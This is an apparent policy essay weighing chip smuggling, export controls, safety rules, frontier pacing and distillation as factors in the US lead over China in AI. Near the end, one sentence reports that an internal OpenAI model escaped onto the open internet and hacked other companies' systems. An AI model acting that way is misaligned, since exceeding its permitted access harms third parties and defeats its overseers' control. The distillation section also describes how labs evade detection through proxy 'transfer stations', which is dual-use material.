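IFP treated the 140,000 smuggled chips as H100s, calculated that they equalled 4% of American production in 2024, and applied the same percentage to 2026. Because production had grown more than sevenfold, smugglers would at that rate move over a million H100-equivalents in one year. If smuggling in 2024 was at the bottom of the CNAS range, the US lead in 2026 would be about 28 to 1. If 300,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, it would be about 7 to 1. IFP's figure does not corroborate the CNAS figure, because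 IFP's Fist co-wrote the simulation that CNAS used.

Smuggling has continued. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written statement he said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Neither the investigation nor Huang's testimony shows whether the number of chips smuggled each year is closer to tens of thousands or a million.

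### The H200 decision

The Trump administration refused to allow B30A sales, then in December 2025 decided to permit sales of the H200, an older chip with the H100's processor and more memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) had just argued that the H200 was far from obsolete. Chips of its generation powered 18 of the 20 largest publicly documented AI clusters, and a Chinese lab could match an American training cluster for about 50% more money. IFP estimated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the US lead in 2026 chips to between 4 to 1 and 1.3 to 1. If American labs learned to use a faster 4-bit mode of calculation that the H200 lacks, the lead would be between 6.7 to 1 and 2.1 to 1.

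The administration's January 2026 rule limits shipments to China to half as many of each chip as American customers have bought (CNAS, *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*, 2026). Every chip must pass through a US testing facility on its way from Taiwan, which lets the government collect a 25% import tariff.

CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85% of them to American users. The allowance is half of those American sales, or 850,000 chips, and including a comparable AMD chip raises it to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would make about 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. The allowance equals about 235,000 B300-equivalents, which is less than IFP's 4% for smuggling. If China bought the full allowance on top of the smuggled chips, IFP's ratio would fall from about 12 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

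China doesn't appear to have come close to taking up that offer. By mid-January Chinese customs had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. It is unclear how many H200s arrived before sales stopped, so the 890,000 is only an upper limit on deliveries.

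CNAS had other doubts about the rule. Exporters must certify that the military won't use the chips, but Chinese law obliges companies to assist the military, and anyone can redirect a chip once it is inside China. Exporters must also certify that sales to China don't delay American orders. That promise is hard to believe, because the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, had said its advanced capacity was about a third of what customers wanted. The shortage also makes the last column of IFP's table the more realistic one.

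### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to writing stricter controls into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security Act in mid-November. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach the measures. Both chambers still have to pass the final text and the president has to sign it. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed.

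Besides targeting remote use, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them.

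The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether an exported chip has been diverted. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET assessed the options. In the simplest, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. CSET found this more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended supplementing it with a small number of them.

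The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 let the department choose the method, including periodic audits. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, sensibly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The bill also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, which is a long time when Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year.

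### Do the controls work?

Critics say that controls cost American companies sales, push China to build its own chips and let chips through anyway. The complaint about sales looks weak for Nvidia at present. As long as TSMC can't make enough chips for everyone, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer. In 2022 CSET warned that a sudden and total embargo would be catastrophic, but no such embargo came, and the AI boom has since created demand elsewhere. Companies that make chipmaking machines are more exposed. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and tighter rules would directly reduce that revenue.

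The argument about self-sufficiency is harder to dismiss. Huang told senators that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, and supporters of sales add that Huawei grows by serving the demand Nvidia leaves unmet. IFP replies that Huawei can't meet that demand. In 2025 the US and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors, adjusted for quality. Only 5 to 20% of Huawei's AI chips were usable, against a likely 60 to 80% of Nvidia's, which raises the advantage to more than 170 times. Every Huawei AI chip that outside analysts had publicly taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, stockpiled before the rules tightened.

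These figures show that American sales in 2026 would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's, but they don't cover what Huawei will be able to make in 2032. Khan predicted in 2019 that China would very probably fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, and Reuters has since reported that China has apparently built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. IFP points out that turning a prototype into a commercial machine usually takes years. Ryan Fedasiuk, lead author of CSET's 2022 study, argued when it appeared that China was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its chip industry, so controls could hardly make it try harder.

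Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and then the H200 when Washington was willing to sell them. This supports Fedasiuk, because it suggests that the Chinese government wants independence whatever the US does. It also counts against IFP's more alarming scenarios, since IFP had expected Chinese restrictions to be short-lived and Chinese firms to buy H200s in significant volumes. If Beijing keeps turning the chips away, allowing sales does less damage than IFP's model implies, and banning them achieves less.

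Chip controls can hold back a competitor even if some chips leak through. Chinese technology companies have repeatedly named the shortage of AI chips as the greatest bottleneck in their AI work, according to IFP, and they were still short of chips in 2025, when smuggling was well under way. It is unclear from their complaints how many months the shortage has set them back.

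## Do leaks cost the US more than safety rules do?

None of the four institutes has directly compared leaks with safety rules. The fullest attempt is *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, an essayist who belongs to none of them. He took his chip figures from IFP and estimated the cost of safety rules himself.

### Alexander's estimate

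Alexander starts from the claim that the US has ten times as much compute as China. He then estimates the cost of the safety bills debated in 2025: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. These would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

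Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, run similar tests on public models, and Alexander estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for testing at a company like OpenAI. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and location checks on chips, which he thought would be the next demands. If training costs 2% more, a developer that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best can train one about 9.8 times bigger.

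Chip sales, by contrast, would cut the American advantage to about twofold. Alexander calls this "orders of magnitude worse than any safety regulation".

His tenfold advantage covers all the compute each country has, but his twofold advantage covers only chips added in 2026 and fits IFP's scenario in which Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output. Under IFP's more conservative sales scenario, the advantage in total compute would fall from about ninefold to about fourfold by the end of the year, which is still a far bigger loss than 2%.

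The effects of leaks and safety rules can both be measured in months of US lead. In a newer IFP paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) attribute a lead of about eight months in model capabilities to the tenfold compute advantage. If every doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, the US loses 8 × log(*a*/*b*) ÷ log 10 months when the advantage falls from *a* to *b*.

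| Change | Compute ratio | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety bills add 2% to training costs | 10 to 9.8 | 2 days |
| Safety bills add 20% | 10 to 8.3 | 19 days |
| Safety rules double training costs | 10 to 5 | 2.4 months |
| Conservative chip sales, total compute | 9 to 4 | 2.8 months |
| Chip sales as Alexander describes them | 10 to 2 | 5.6 months |

This conversion is crude because it attributes the whole lead to compute and ignores talent and algorithms. But even if Alexander's estimate were off by a factor of ten, the bills would shorten the US lead by less than three weeks. He also imagines ten rules that each add 10% to the cost of training, which together would double it, and he concedes that burdens on that scale could change the outcome of a close race.

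### Why Sacks and Huang disagree

Alexander mainly criticizes David Sacks, who as the White House's "AI and crypto czar" opposed safety regulation and tried to dismantle chip controls. Just Security reports that when DeepSeek released R1, Sacks himself said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, which is one way capabilities leak.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang holds the same two positions. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reported that he dissented in September 2026 when the heads of several frontier labs backed a slowdown. Huang has also said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Leavy (2026) states the case against slowing down in its title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

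Alexander finds it inconsistent to worry about China when discussing safety rules and then sell it chips. The two positions are consistent if leadership means market share, so that the US leads when the world uses American technology. On that view, safety rules and export controls do similar damage because both drive customers away from American firms. A compute ratio can't settle this disagreement because it is about what leadership means.

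Alexander partly shares this view. He expects China to compete mainly in applications, such as factories and drones, and he worries about laws that burden the users of AI. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would make schools, hospitals and businesses assess their systems for discrimination every year. His 1 to 2% figure therefore covers only rules that require a few very rich companies to disclose and test.

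### What a delay would cost

The estimate also leaves out rules intended to slow AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, he proposed a legal mechanism for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to prevent a runaway process in which AI models build their own successors without human understanding.

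*After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put China seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If the lead shrank by the full length of the wait, a 60-day wait would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead, and a 90-day wait about two fifths of a seven-month lead. By the conversion above, a 90-day wait would shorten the lead slightly more than conservative chip sales would. Alexander's conclusion about paperwork therefore doesn't extend to waiting, at least in this worst case for a single wait.

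The real loss could be much smaller, because the rule would block only one use of the new model. Researchers could keep using the previous model, and the wait itself would not stop the company from testing or selling the new one. Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models would also have less to copy if the frontier moved more slowly.

Delaying one stage of AI development can slow progress very little when other work continues. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the delay.

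But waits recur, and their cost can build up. Lifland also modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. It delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay equals roughly 45 to 70% of today's lead. These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland calls the assumption that the rule would catch every small improvement generous. (He wants a longer wait, since to him the delay is the benefit.)

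These calculations all assume that China doesn't slow down too. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing, and if both countries waited, the gap between them would change much less. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer if Beijing refuses is that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei backs all three chip bills before Congress, so in effect he would use chip controls to make up for the delay.

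### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic loosened its own safety commitments in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In the November essay, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited the great benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

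The second of those reasons is the argument that safety commitments give a rival the lead. Yet Anthropic also makes the security-first argument, saying that the US largely needs to avoid "squandering our advantage" in compute. A company can evidently believe that leaks are the bigger danger and still not want to be bound to stop while its rivals continue.

Anthropic seems to have gained little speed by dropping its promise to pause. Such a promise slows a company only once something triggers it, so dropping it saves no time until then. By November the company was slowing down voluntarily. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to build their successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Fourteen days is about 6% of the US lead over China.

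Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive was recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. The newspaper attributed this to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. Much of that pressure comes from competition with other American labs, and a law that made all of them wait would remove that part, though the pressure to keep up with China would remain.

### Distillation

If a long wait can take months off the US lead, the security-first argument depends on leaks doing the same. The best documented leak of 2026 was through distillation, which required neither stolen weights nor smuggled chips. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have drawn billions of tokens from Claude, GPT,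 Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

The companies reportedly buy access through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations", which hide who is asking and from where. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If an American company blocks one route, software switches to another. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

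The paper does not measure how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model, and some of its detail is careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

The most prominent case is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. Two months later, the security agencies said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train K3. The White House also said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips through cloud services in Thailand. Fist and colleagues list such renting among the legal gaps in the controls. If both charges are right, Moonshot built what was then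 China's best model with an American model's outputs and American chips, without having to steal model weights or smuggle chips into China.

In a joint report published on November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They also warned that Chinese models no longer trail American ones by a safe six months in cybersecurity. In September, an American developer had reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

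Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, so Zhipu (Z.AI) would have struggled to distil it directly. But Rosen and Covino noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar cyber capabilities, and the security agencies say Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. Zhipu may have gained the capabilities this way, although the sequence of events doesn't prove it. Withholding a model does little to contain its capabilities if another lab sells a model with similar ones.

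Ryan Fedasiuk, who led CSET's 2022 study of Chinese military purchases, thinks Washington overstates how much distillation helps Chinese labs. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he argues that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that Moonshot developed its method for coordinating swarms of AI agents itself. Ending distillation attacks, he writes, would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He would punish the fraud that Chinese labs use to get access to American models but would not restrict distillation itself, since every AI lab uses it.

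The only estimate in months comes from the American industry. Fist and colleagues cite it for their claim that countering distillation could add about seven months to the lead. If the estimate is right, distillation has cut a potential 15-month lead almost in half, a larger loss than two 90-day waits would cause. But American labs have an interest in a high figure. They have been pressing Congress about distillation since at least February 2026, when OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for it, as Mahmood told the committee in April. The estimate is also compatible with Fedasiuk's view, because without distillation Chinese labs would still make progress of their own, but from further behind.

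Tighter security for model weights wouldn't prevent distillation, because a distiller needs only the answers a model gives its customers. A distiller with a paid account also looks much like a legitimate customer. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies must trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to access.

Chip controls help only a little more against distillation. The American company's chips produce the answers that the distiller trains on, and the distiller skips much of the expensive reinforcement learning behind them. The controls still limit the size of the model that learns from those answers, and a small model gains less from a much larger teacher.

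The remaining option is detection. The security agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This is close to the monitoring labs already do to catch hackers and scammers, so a lab that cut back its misuse monitoring to move faster could make distillation easier.

### Rules that cover both

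Some safety laws already cover security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Alexander called it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation, but a duty to disclose is much weaker than a duty to reach a given level of protection.

SB 53 also requires little in other respects. Both it and New York's RAISE Act cost little partly because they leave so much out. In 2026, an OpenAI model that the company was using internally got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. According to Fist and colleagues, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

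The same IFP paper, from August 2026, is the closest any of the four institutes has come to joining the two agendas. It recommends that Congress require transparency about how labs manage the risks of automated AI research, along with incident reports and whistleblower protections. It also recommends that the government prepare for "pacing", which means setting thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging any lab that crosses one to move chips and staff to safety work or useful applications.

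Their plan includes tighter chip controls, action against distillation and a prototype data centre at one of RAND's top two security levels. They argue that a longer lead would make it easier for the government and the labs to justify more risk management. On this view, the US protects its lead partly so that it can use some of it for safety, and a lab that loosened its safety commitments to save time would give up part of what the lead is meant to provide.

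Cutting security would save more money than cutting safety tests. Fist and colleagues cite a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for one enterprise-scale secure data centre that only runs finished models. That is more than ten times what Alexander allowed for a company's safety tests, and it excludes the productivity that would be lost at RAND's top security levels.

Delaying a model for safety can also improve security. Amodei said that postponing its next model let Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

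Security measures can cause delays too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. By Parekh's count, they were off the market for twenty days, longer than the wait Anthropic later imposed on itself. The withdrawal probably hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research.
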